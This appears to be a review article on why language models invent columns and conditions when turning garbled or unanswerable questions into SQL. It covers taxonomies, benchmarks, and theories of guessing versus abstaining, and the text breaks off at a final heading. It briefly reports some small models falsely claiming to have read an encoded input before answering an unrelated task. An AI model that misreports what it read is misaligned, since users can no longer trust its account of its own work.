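# Malformed input, language-model hallucination and invented elements in generated SQL and code

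## How a question becomes a query, and what can go wrong with the question

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data from a database. It lets people who have never learned SQL get answers from a database. A relational database stores data in tables with named columns, and its schema lists those tables and columns, along with the column types and the links between tables. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a table of orders, where the question "How many orders were placed in 2023?" becomes `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Orders WHERE year = 2023`.

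Early systems relied on hand-written rules and templates. Large language models, neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, have since largely replaced them. A model can respond to a garbled question with a fluent query that may contain a column the database lacks or a condition nobody asked for. Researchers call this hallucination, meaning generated content with no basis in the request, the supplied context or the world.

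### From prompt to query

The model receives a prompt that normally contains some instructions, the schema and the user's question. *OpenSearch-SQL* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) puts the schema first, then a set of rules, then the question. *Before Generation, Align it!* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2024) lays out similar material as Python code, with a field for background knowledge and an instruction not to select more than the question asks for. This prompt ends mid-line, right after the word `SELECT`, so the model has to continue a query that has already been started.

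Turning a question into a query involves two tasks. Schema linking matches the words of the question to the tables and columns they refer to, for instance "enrolled students" to a table called `Student`. The other task, which Qu and colleagues call logical synthesis, is building the right operations around those names, such as filters, joins between tables, sums and sorting.

Dave and colleagues write the whole task as

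Q̂ = argmax_Q Pr(Q | q, S)

where q is the question, S the schema and Q̂ the query that the system returns. Of all possible queries, the system should return the one with the highest probability given this question and this schema. The formula has no value for "no query". If q is nonsense, every candidate may have a low probability, but one of them still comes out on top.

No model can compare all possible queries, so in practice it writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. The probability of a query y₁, y₂, … is then a product of steps:

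Pr(Q | q, S) = ∏ₜ Pr(yₜ | q, S, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and what it has written so far, and the program running it picks one. Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau (2021) reported in *PICARD* that there are tens of thousands of tokens to choose from at each step, and that models fine-tuned for SQL often produced invalid code. No part of this process checks whether the question makes sense. A general-purpose chat model can write a clarifying question instead of SQL, but only does so when its training or instructions have made that the more likely continuation.

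Engineers can add checks on the generated query. Scholak and colleagues attached a parser that rejects inadmissible tokens as the model writes. *T5QL* (2022) describes a related constraint under which the system always returns an answer, and the answer is nearly always valid SQL. Neither check detects a garbled question, and the resulting query may even look more credible because it passed.

Some evidence, from small models and clean, synthetic questions, suggests that a model settles the shape of a query before linking it to the data. In *TinySQL*, Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues (2025) trained models of 33 million to 1 billion parameters and examined which tokens gained probability at each layer. SQL keywords did so in earlier layers and table names only in deeper ones. In a separate test, they swapped names in either the question or the schema and found that their smallest model, trained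 on the simplest queries, took table names from the schema and column names from the question. Copying column names from the question works when the question and schema use identical names, as they did in that dataset, but it would fail on a misspelled column name because the question would not contain the correct one.

### How researchers score the queries

Two public benchmarks, Spider and BIRD, recur throughout this literature. Spider has 10,181 questions over 200 databases, and BIRD has 12,751 question–query pairs over 95 larger and messier ones. The usual score is execution accuracy, the share of questions for which the model's query returns the same result as a human-written reference query. *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIRD and reported scores of 54.89% for GPT-4 and 92.96% for people. The best published test result on BIRD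 that Dave and colleagues list is 81.67%.

These scores call for some caution even when the questions are clean. Two different queries can return the same rows by coincidence, and the reference queries are themselves often wrong. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found annotation errors in 52.8% of a widely used BIRD subset. The scores also reveal little about how a system handles flawed questions. When a reference query in BIRD returned an empty result, experts changed the conditions in the question until it returned something, so a high score on BIRD shows how well a system answers questions that have answers.

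### Three ways for a question to be flawed

Writers often confuse three separate problems. Malformed input is a request that is misspelled, ungrammatical, cut off, garbled or syntactically invalid. A false-premise request is well formed but assumes something that does not exist or cannot be done. An unanswerable question is one that no query on the given database can answer.

Suppose a database has a single table, `employees(id, name, salary, dept_id)`. "Shw salry of all employes" is malformed, but its meaning is clear and the database can answer it. "When did each employee join?" is grammatical, but the database can't answer it because the table holds no dates. "List the salaries in department 40" rests on a false premise if the company's departments are numbered 1 to 12.

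The labels can overlap, because malformation concerns the wording, a false premise concerns what the user assumes, and answerability concerns the fit between question and database. The question about joining dates also wrongly assumes that somebody recorded them. A few typos would make it malformed as well. If an administrator added the missing column, the question would become answerable with the same wording.

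Existing classifications of questions differ. *Did You Ask a Good Question?* (2020), an early attempt at sorting questions before translating them, separates answerable questions from small talk, questions that need outside knowledge, ambiguous questions and requests beyond common SQL grammar. *ABISS* (2026) defines an unanswerable question much as above and distinguishes it from an ambiguous one, which two or more non-equivalent queries fit. Saxer (2025), in *Query Carefully*, counts ambiguous questions as unanswerable, while noting that they are syntactically valid. *AmbiSQL* (2025) treats false premises as a type of ambiguity and gives the example of a query about participants in events that never took place.

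It is hard to draw a clear line between answerable and unanswerable questions. *PRACTIQ* (2024) counts a question as unanswerable if the value it filters on is missing from the database. By that definition, a question about department 40 is unanswerable if the database has no such department. Yet `WHERE dept_id = 40` translates the question faithfully, and the empty result is arguably the right answer, though not a very helpful one.

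### Unfamiliar is not the same as broken

Out-of-distribution input is input unlike the data on which the model was trained. Input can be malformed without being out-of-distribution, or the reverse.

Everyday text is full of misspellings, so a large model's training data probably contains many of them. Real users of database interfaces also type fragments. *GLARE* (2026) describes a question-to-SQL interface for exploring explanations of a machine-learning model, and gives "top chair classroom" as a typical case. On 500 test questions with spelling errors added, its fine-tuned model matched the expected output 79.6% of the time, against 48.7% for a baseline built from hand-written patterns. In *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026), a system for clinicians lost 5.9 percentage points of exact-match accuracy when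 a clinical term contained a typing error. Brand names, abbreviations and lower-case text changed the score by only −0.3 to +1.3 points. This direct evidence on malformed questions suggests that typos cause a real but limited loss of accuracy, perhaps a larger one when they occur in the one word that carries the meaning. The figures do not show how many of the failed queries contained invented columns.

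A clearly worded question can be out of distribution when paired with a schema that lacks the column it needs, even if the question and the schema are each ordinary. "When did each employee join?" is a common kind of question, but training data may rarely pair it with a schema that has no dates. Fine-tuning on BIRD would give a model thousands of questions followed by a working query and, if the experts' checks caught every unanswerable question, none for which the right response was to write no query. Outsiders can rarely establish whether a particular commercial model's other training data included such pairs.

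### One garbled question, two queries

The following example is constructed, and no model produced it. The database again holds only `employees(id, name, salary, dept_id)`, and the user types:

`show salry emp from where dept top ???`

Here are two queries that a system might return.

Output A:

```sql
SELECT e.name, e.salary FROM employees e
WHERE e.department = 'Sales' ORDER BY e.hire_date DESC
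```

Output B:

```sql
SELECT e.name, e.salary FROM employees e
WHERE e.dept_id = 3
```

Both are partly right, because the user evidently wants employees' salaries and `name` is a fair reading of "emp". Describing the rest requires two more terms. In a generated query, an off-schema element is a table or column that the database does not have, and an off-question element is a condition, value, join or ordering that the question did not ask for.

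| Element | Output | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `department` | A | off-schema | the table has `dept_id` and no column called `department` |
| `hire_date` | A | off-schema | the table has no dates |
| `'Sales'` | A | off-question | the user named no department |
| the ordering by `hire_date` | A | off-question | "top" might justify sorting by salary, hardly by date of hiring |
| `3` | B | off-question | no number appears in the request |

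Output A also shows how one invention can lead to another. Once the model has written `e.department =`, SQL requires something to compare it with, and a department name is the natural continuation. Each token follows reasonably from the one before it, even though the query matches neither the table nor what the user asked for.

When someone runs A, the database returns an error because it cannot find the columns. B runs because every name in it exists, and the user gets a list of the people in department 3, or an empty list if there is no such department. The department was a guess, whereas a colleague given the same note would have asked what "top" meant. A contains four inventions and B only this one, but B is more dangerous because nothing on the screen suggests that anything was guessed.

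### The taxonomy of Qu and colleagues

Later work takes its categories for such inventions from Qu and colleagues, who describe their study as the first systematic one of hallucination in text-to-SQL. They distinguish schema-based hallucinations, which arise during schema linking, from logic-based hallucinations, which arise during logical synthesis, and divide each type into three subtypes.

| Family | Subtype | Share | What goes wrong, with an example |
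|---|---|---|---|
| Schema-based | Schema contradiction | 30% | The query contradicts the structure of the database: it looks for `language` in a table of card sets, when the column sits in a table of translations |
| Schema-based | Attribute overanalysis | 49% | The query returns columns nobody wanted: a question about who the tallest player is brings back the height as well |
| Schema-based | Value misrepresentation | 24% | The query uses a plausible format that the data do not have: `'M'` where the database stores `'Male'` |
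| Logic-based | Join redundancy | 15% | The query joins a table that it does not need |
| Logic-based | Clause abuse | 25% | The query misuses a clause such as `GROUP BY`, which disturbs the order or number of results |
| Logic-based | Mathematical delusion | 17% | The query calls an imagined function, such as `DIVIDE`, in place of real arithmetic |

The shares add up to 160%, so they cannot be parts of a single total. Presumably one query can fall under several headings, but Qu and colleagues do not state the denominator. The percentages are best read as a rough ranking. The most common fault, an extra column in the result, is also one of the mildest. Some of these hallucinations, such as a redundant join, may leave the result unchanged, so they are not always errors in the usual sense.

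The meaning of "hallucination" varies a good deal from one paper to the next. Xie and colleagues include non-existent columns, altered column names and values matched with the wrong column, which is close to the schema-based family. They also include syntax errors, failures to follow the prompt and random variation between runs. Hallucination rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare without checking what each paper counted.

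All six examples that Qu and colleagues print start from well-formed questions with a definite answer. Since models invent things in SQL even when the question is well formed, anyone claiming that malformed input causes invention has to show that models invent more when the input is malformed.

The choice of examples also limits what the taxonomy can describe. In the constructed example, `department` and `hire_date` are schema contradictions, and the stray ordering could be classed as clause abuse. The `3` in output B doesn't fit any of the six subtypes well. It fills a gap that the user left open, but it has the right format for a real column and may well match a real department. Qu and colleagues define hallucinations as contradictions of the question, the schema or the rules of SQL, and the `3` contradicts none of them.

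## The view that unfamiliar input pushes a model back to its training averages

One view is that a guessed value, such as the department number 3, reflects what was common in training. When a request gives the model little information, the output follows those common patterns, and it reads fluently because the training text did. On this view, garbled wording removes the information that would have made some other output more probable, but doesn't itself produce any particular invention.

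The experiments behind this view tested models on translation, image classification, quiz questions and summaries. None of them had a model write SQL, so applying their results to databases is an inference.

### Fluent translations of some other sentence

The view began in machine translation research. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018, cited in later work as Lee et al.) describes translations "completely untethered from the source material". The researchers found that many common variants of the neural translation systems of the time could produce them. To test for this, they altered the source sentence slightly and checked whether the translation changed drastically.

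In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) ran a simple version of this test from German to English. The model first translates a sentence. If the result overlaps reasonably with the reference translation, the program puts each of 30 common words in front of the German sentence, one at a time, and has the model translate each version. A new translation that has almost nothing in common with the first counts as a hallucination.

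They suspected that the vulnerable sentences were the ones a model had memorised. To test this, they trained ten small models, each with 42 million parameters, on different random subsets of the same 160,000 sentence pairs. A pair has a high memorisation score if models that saw it in training translate it much better than models that did not. Of the 100 most memorised sentences, 51 produced at least one hallucination, compared with one of 100 sentences drawn at random from the rest. When memorisation is scored by exact matches instead, the gap shrinks to 8 against 4.

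This result fits poorly with a simple version of the view, because the vulnerable sentences came from the training data and adding one common word hardly makes a sentence unusual. Perhaps the model had learned each sentence as a unit, so a small change broke the match and left it with nothing more general to use. If so, an input can be unfamiliar to a model even when it looks ordinary to a person.

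In a second experiment, Raunak and colleagues examined where the unrelated text comes from. They took 21 English sentences, repeated each 1,000 times, and paired every copy with a different, unrelated German sentence. They trained the model on these pairs along with the normal data, then had it translate 21 German sentences it had not seen. It hallucinated on nine of them, and eight of those outputs were copied word for word from the training data. For example, it translated a German sentence about an unpleasant situation as a football player's remark about a victory. When the added pairs were equally wrong but never repeated, the model hallucinated on seven sentences and copied nothing. A model trained without the bad pairs hallucinated on none.

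So the bad pairs caused the hallucinations, and the repetition largely determined their content. The effect was weaker from English to German, where only two of the 21 outputs were hallucinations, though both were copies. Scores on the ordinary German–English test set barely changed (33.3 against 33.7 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap), so someone checking only those scores would have missed the problem.

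*Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) notes that hallucinated translations are rare without such interference. To collect enough of them, *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) added misspellings, stray capital letters and random extra words to English sentences before translation into Chinese. The misspellings yielded 623 hallucinated translations, the capitals 270 and the extra words 1,307. These alterations are similar to the malformed input that database users produce. But the figures are totals, so we cannot tell from them how often a misspelling causes a hallucination.

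There is also some evidence that the source sentence has little influence on a hallucinated translation. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) measured how much each source word contributes to a translation and found that a hallucinating model "largely ignores" the source. However, the researchers corrupted the beginning of the translation and left the source sentence intact. Their experiment is therefore closer to a model continuing a query after inventing a column than to a model receiving a garbled question.

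### Reversion to the optimal constant solution

The translation studies showed outputs coming loose from the input, but offered no general rule for where they would land. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, proposed one for neural networks in general. As inputs get further from the training data, they argued, predictions tend to approach a fixed value, the optimal constant solution. This is the best prediction a network could make if it had to give the same one for every input:

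f\* = argmin_f (1/N) Σᵢ L(f, yᵢ)

The y's are the N correct answers in the training data, and L is the loss, a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. The inputs do not appear in the formula. If 60% of the training photographs show cats and 40% show dogs, the optimal constant for an ordinary classifier is "60% cat, 40% dog", whatever is in the picture.

To test this, Kang and colleagues varied the distance between training and test data. They rotated handwritten digits, added noise to photographs, and replaced photographs with sketches of the same kinds of object. They also used skin images of patients from different countries and product reviews by different reviewers. To measure the distance, they trained a small separate classifier to tell the test data from the training data and used its average confidence as a score. The score ranges from 0.5, when the classifier could not tell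 them apart, to 1, when it separated them perfectly.

Across eight datasets, predictions moved closer to the constant as the score rose. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the trained network's layers, which respond strongly to patterns in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns poorly, so its signal shrinks from one layer to the next until the output depends mostly on the network's built-in constants, which are close to the optimal constant solution.

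Seven of the eight datasets consist of images. In the eighth, the model sorted product reviews into categories and did not generate text. To sharpen the contrast, the researchers kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the model had misclassified, and this selection might itself favour hesitant predictions.

They also report exceptions. Images optimised to fool a classifier push its predictions away from the constant. A model that estimated people's ages from photographs reverted to the constant as expected when the pictures were blurred, but predicted higher ages when speckled noise was added. Kang and colleagues suspect that it treated the uneven texture as wrinkles. A damaged question could have a similar effect. The word "top" in a string of fragments is a strong cue for sorting, even if the user meant something else by it, and a query built on that cue would be wrong for a reason other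 than reverting to a training average.

### The blind guess

A language model has usually learned a great deal before anyone fine-tunes it, that is, trains it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. This changes which average matters. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, divide the fine-tuning examples into familiar ones, which draw on things the model already knows, and unfamiliar ones, which don't. On a familiar example, the model can reduce its loss by connecting the question to the right answer. On an unfamiliar example it has no such connection to build on, but it can still reduce its loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. Kang and colleagues call the result an intelligent "blind guess":

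P_unf(y) = argmin_P Σ L(P(y), sᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar examples only

Here sᵢ is the target answer or reward rule that training uses to judge the response to example i. P_unf is the response distribution, the same for every question, that gives the lowest total loss over the unfamiliar examples. The hypothesis is that a model learns this distribution during fine-tuning and falls back on it when a later question is also unfamiliar.

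They tested it on Llama 2 7B, Meta's open seven-billion-parameter model, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU and short trivia questions from TriviaQA. They measured familiarity by asking the model each question before fine-tuning. An MMLU question counted as unfamiliar if the model gave the right answer a probability below roughly 70%, and a TriviaQA question counted as unfamiliar if more than six of twelve sampled answers were wrong.

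| Fine-tuning | What the unfamiliar examples rewarded | Response as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, target answers | A, B, C and D equally often | approached an even spread over the four letters |
| MMLU, target answers | B half the time, C half the time | approached 50% B and 50% C |
| TriviaQA, target answers | the correct answer | more and more wrong answers |
| TriviaQA, target answers | "I don't know" | more and more "I don't know" |
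| Both, by reward | guessing over abstaining | more and more guesses |
| Both, by reward | abstaining over guessing | more and more abstentions |

The B-and-C condition is the most informative. Half the training examples were familiar, with answers spread evenly over the four letters, and half were unfamiliar, with answers split evenly between B and C. Across the whole set, B and C were therefore each the answer 37.5% of the time, and A and D 12.5% each. But the model's answers to unfamiliar questions approached the 50–50 split of the unfamiliar half, even when the correct answer was A or D. "Training averages" is therefore a slightly loose name for this view, because the relevant average covers only the examples that the model could not work out.

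A control condition on TriviaQA supports the same reading. Kang and colleagues used the same number of "I don't know" labels but did not tie them to unfamiliar questions. In this run, the model's tendency to say "I don't know" did not depend on how familiar a question was, so the placement of the labels in the original run had taught the model when to abstain.

The reward experiments come down to simple arithmetic. A correct answer earned +2 and a wrong one −3. With four options and no idea which is right, a guess is worth on average

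¼ × 2 + ¾ × (−3) = −1.75

If abstaining scores −3, the same as a wrong answer, guessing is the better choice. If abstaining scores zero, guessing is worse unless the chance of being right exceeds 60%, the point above which 2p − 3(1 − p) is positive. The fine-tuned models shifted in the direction expected from these scores.

The same pattern appears less neatly in longer outputs. After ordinary fine-tuning on plot summaries, the model described *Sam and Friends*, a puppet series, as the story of a small yellow dog called Sam who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The description follows the form of a plot summary and takes Sam's name from the request, but the dog and the boy are invented. Kang and colleagues then trained the model with a scoring model that gave low scores to claims it could not judge. The share of true facts in its plot summaries rose from 45% to 80%, compared with 54% under a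 standard scoring model, and its description of *Sam and Friends* shrank to one sentence about short films featuring puppets.

### How a blind guess would become a stock filter

In a hypothetical example, a company fine-tunes a model on its employees' questions, 100 of which use in-house jargon absent from the model's earlier training data. Of the reference queries for those questions, 60 contain `WHERE status = 'active'`, 25 contain `WHERE status = 'closed'`, and 15 have no filter. If the model can't connect the jargon with the filters, it can still learn these proportions.

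The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct choice. Under this loss, the best blind guess is exactly 60%, 25% and 15%, with an average loss of 0.94. Spreading the probability evenly over the three choices gives 1.10, and putting 98% on `'active'` with 1% on each of the others gives 1.85. Training therefore does not reward certainty about `'active'`. But a program that always picks the most probable continuation will write the `'active'` filter every time, even though it fitted only 60 cases in 100.

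An employee later types `lst cstmr regn ???`. If the model can't make out the question, it may add `WHERE status = 'active'` to the end of the query. If the table has a `status` column, this filter is an off-question element, and the list leaves out inactive customers without warning. If the column has another name, the filter is an off-schema element.

If the reference responses to those 100 questions had been requests for clarification, the blind guess would have been to ask for clarification. Every answer in BIRD is a query, so there is no such default.

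The example leaves out something important, which is that the model can still read the schema when the question is broken. A model that ignored the question but not the schema would be guessing from

Pr(Q | S) = Σ_q Pr(q | S) Pr(Q | q, S)

This guess averages over all the questions people might ask about that database, weighted by how often they ask them, so it would mostly use tables and columns that exist. The view therefore explains plausible conditions that nobody asked for better than it explains columns that the database lacks. It can explain those columns only if the schema was also hard for the model to use, perhaps because its column names were cryptic, or if a habit from training was strong enough to override the schema.

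### More concepts from less meaning

Apart from the measurements of shrinking signals, the evidence so far about what happens inside a model comes mainly from its outputs. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) examined the internal activity of language and vision models given input with little or no meaning.

They used sparse autoencoders. At each layer, a model represents a token as a long list of numbers (768 of them in one of the language models studied), and no single number has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites this list as a sum of entries from a much larger dictionary:

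x ≈ f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + b

Here x is the list of numbers, each d is a dictionary entry, each f is how strongly that entry is present, and b is a constant. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding x accurately and penalises it for a high total strength, which pushes most of the f's to zero. Researchers then look at which inputs activate an entry most. If nearly all of them are pictures of elephants, they call the entry an elephant concept.

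In the first experiment, Suresh and colleagues gave a vision model 1.3 million images of random noise and trained autoencoders on the resulting activity. They then checked the dictionary entries against 50,000 real photographs. Many entries responded to a single concept, such as elephants or carved pumpkins, although the autoencoders had never processed activity from a real picture. Some entries could also change the model's output. When the researchers added one of these to the model's activity on 32 unrelated photographs, the label switched to that entry's concept every time.

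The input in the text experiment is more like a garbled question. Suresh and colleagues cut ordinary text into chunks, shuffled them, and counted the active concepts in Pythia-160m, a language model with 160 million parameters and twelve layers. Shuffling changed the count most at layer 9.

| Text given to the model | Average number of active concepts at layer 9 |
|---|---|
| Normal | 67.55 |
| Shuffled in chunks of 30 words | 71.42 |
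| Shuffled in chunks of 10 words | 80.23 |
| Shuffled in chunks of 6 words | 91.48 |
| Shuffled in pairs of words | 130.36 |
| Shuffled word by word | 149.03 |

The count more than doubled as the text lost its order, but it stayed at about 13 at layer 3 and rose only from 11 to 15 at the last layer. Shuffling images had a much smaller effect, about 4% at the most affected layer. Suresh and colleagues conclude that a model given less structured input imposes more structure of its own. Part of the rise may instead come from how the text autoencoders were trained. They learned their dictionary from normal prose, so they may need more entries to describe activity that the dictionary doesn't fit.

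To connect concepts with hallucination, they had Gemma 2B-IT, a two-billion-parameter model from Google, summarise 1,006 articles. A separate model scored each summary from 0 to 1 for content that the article did not support. They then used a linear model to predict that score from the concepts the prompt had activated before the summary was generated. Using concepts from layer 11, the linear model explained 27% of the variation in scores on articles not used to fit it, and it correctly predicted whether a summary would score above or below the median 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Using concepts from layer 18, it could not predict the scores.

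They also switched off the ten concepts most closely tied to high scores, out of 16,384, and had the model write the summaries again. Among the worst quarter of summaries, the average score fell from 0.91 to 0.72. In one summary, the model had invented a completion date for a review of elderly care in Wales, and the new version left the date out. Switching off ten concepts chosen at random would be a useful comparison, because almost any disturbance might improve summaries picked for being so bad.

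The articles in this test were ordinary, unshuffled texts. One experiment shows that scrambled text activates more concepts, and another shows that the pattern of active concepts in a normal prompt partly predicts invention in the output. It is reasonable to guess that scrambling a text prompt causes more invention by activating extra concepts, but these experiments don't show it. There is slightly more evidence for images, because the vision model mislabelled shuffled pictures more often than intact ones.

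These findings are also in tension with the 2023 study by Kang and colleagues, in which an unfamiliar input produces a weaker signal and a more uniform output. In Suresh and colleagues' account, such input activates many concepts, and different nonsense could activate different ones. Both may be true, because many weakly active concepts can still add up to a small signal. But if reversion to training averages dominates, several unrelated garbled questions about one database should produce much the same SQL query, whereas if the 'many concepts' effect dominates, each should produce a different invention.

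### From unfamiliar content to broken wording

The 2024 experiments by Kang and colleagues are the best-controlled evidence here, but also the furthest from malformed input. Their test questions had the same source and form as the fine-tuning examples, and only the knowledge they required was unfamiliar. Kang and colleagues expect plausible but false answers when the content lies outside what a model learned in pretraining, and "nonsensical" ones when the input is unlike anything in fine-tuning. A badly garbled question arguably belongs to the second case, which their experiments don't test. Their theory may be a better match for a well-formed question about a column that doesn't exist.

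More recent evidence shows models responding fluently to input they failed to read. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) reports that some small open-weight models claimed to have read an encoded input and then answered an unrelated task.

A mildly damaged request, such as one with a misspelling, usually keeps most of its information. The system for clinicians described earlier lost some accuracy to typing errors, but a model that fell back on its training averages at every typo would lose far more. The view clearly applies only where the damage destroys information, for example when a question breaks off before its main condition or the one decisive word is unreadable.

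The results may also not hold for the largest models, a question Suresh and colleagues leave open. The models tested range from translation systems with 42 million parameters to Llama 2 with seven billion. A larger model can probably repair more kinds of damaged input, which would make reversion rarer. When repair fails, however, it might still behave the same way, because on the blind-guess account its behavior then depends on the responses it learned to give to training examples it could not work out.

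None of these studies counts off-schema columns or any other query element, but the B-and-C experiment could be adapted to SQL fairly easily. Researchers could fine-tune two copies of a model on the same questions and schemas, but make one filter common in the first copy's reference queries for hard questions and a different filter common in the second's. They would then give both copies the same garbled questions. If each copy invented the filter that was common in its own training data, that would directly support the habit account. If both copies invented the same things, the cause would have to be the wording of the questions, the schema or the earlier training that the copies share.

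## The view that models invent because training rewards an answer

In the blind-guess experiments, the same kind of model learned either to guess or to abstain on unfamiliar questions, depending on which response earned more reward. According to the second explanation, which builds on that result, a model may have some internal sign that a request is defective and still write a query, because its training and the tests developers use to compare models favour an attempt over "I cannot answer this".

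The evidence comes from a theorem about language models in general, from trivia and reading tests, and from measurements of models' internal activity. None of these studies had a model write SQL, so applying their findings to databases is again an inference.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 600 billion parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

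### From writing an answer to judging one

The theorem concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues show that a model trained on this text will produce some errors even if the text contains none.

They do this by turning the model into a judge. Take a finite set of plausible texts, some valid and the rest errors. The judge receives a text and has to label it valid or not. Half the time the text comes from the training distribution, and half the time it is an error picked at random. Any language model can do this job, because it gives every text a probability: it labels a text valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. A model that judges badly must also write badly:

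err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text generated by the model is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of the judge's labels that are wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid texts and errors.
- δ is a measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the texts it labels valid and the probability of those same texts in the training distribution.

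The proof considers the two kinds of mistake the judge can make. If the judge accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, so the model writes it at least as often as a random pick from the errors would. If the judge rejects valid texts, the total probability the model gives to rejected texts is within δ of what the training distribution gives them. At most |V|/|E| of that probability can fall on valid texts, because each rejected text has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and the rest falls on errors. Adding the two cases gives the bound. The factor of 2 is there because valid texts and errors each make up half of the judge's test.

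Suppose, for example, that the training text doesn't give a certain person's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all, including the right one, and is wrong on half of its test. With δ at zero, the lower bound on the model's error rate is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model is actually wrong 364 times in 365.

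For facts like these, which follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a simpler rule that the error rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

They also prove a version for models that respond to prompts, in which |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of erroneous ones. This version assumes that the prompts resemble those in training. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors on prompts that don't, which presumably include badly garbled questions.

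A model can avoid the bound by being miscalibrated. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is large because the training text usually gives an answer. The bound therefore applies to pretrained models, before developers train them to act as assistants. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, stresses that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. The second half of the argument is about why later training has not taught them to do so reliably.

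### Why guessing wins

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore scores p on average, while abstaining scores zero, so even a very poor guess raises the expected score. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score this way, while the tenth may give partial credit for abstaining. Execution accuracy, the usual score for text-to-SQL, also gives no credit for abstaining, since a request for clarification returns no rows and counts as a failure.

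Developers choose between models partly by their accuracy scores. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

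Their remedy is to put a confidence threshold t in the instructions. A correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a mistake costs t/(1 − t). An answer with probability p of being right is then worth

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

on average, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper prints 2 here, but its own formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.)

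| Threshold t | Cost of a mistake | Average score when 60% sure | Average score when 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

In the 2026 study, Kalai and colleagues tested these four thresholds on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 all four models still scored below zero, so a program that always abstained would have scored higher.

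The researchers also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring it reduced errors but also accuracy, which gives a developer a reason to leave it out. Once the instructions stated the penalty, the safeguard improved every model's score. (With a penalty of zero, where abstaining makes no sense, the model picked the better of its two answers instead.)

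These results fit the view that models have acquired a habit of guessing, but they don't establish what caused it. A model that merely overestimates its chances of being right would also score below zero. The blind-guess experiments are better evidence about the cause because the researchers controlled the rewards.

Changes to fine-tuning data can have a similar effect. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) used *UnknownBench*, a set of tests that mixes answerable questions with ones that rest on false premises or invented concepts. The paper found that a fine-tuning variant called Recall Rewrite led to substantially more refusals of the unanswerable questions than the alternatives did. This variant also led to the most refusals in a separate test of factual accuracy, so some of the gain may be a general reluctance to answer.

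### A prompt with no true continuation

An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024), mentions adversarial and out-of-distribution prompts as one cause of hallucination. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a model asked to complete the sentence "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named...". The elves don't exist, so any list of names would be false. An honest continuation would be something like "actually never mind, I have no idea", but they note that this is unlikely when the training data contain no such retractions.

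A text-to-SQL prompt that ends in `SELECT` puts the model in much the same position. People who publish SQL rarely stop halfway through a query to say that the table lacks the column they need, so the training text contains few examples of this.

The Elves prompt is only an illustration, however. Kalai and Vempala prove their own lower bound for a model that writes without a prompt, and say only that prompts unlike the training data may make hallucination more likely. The Elves prompt is also grammatical and rests on a false premise, so it supports the view more for questions about missing columns than for misspelled or truncated questions.

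### Familiar names and suppressed refusals

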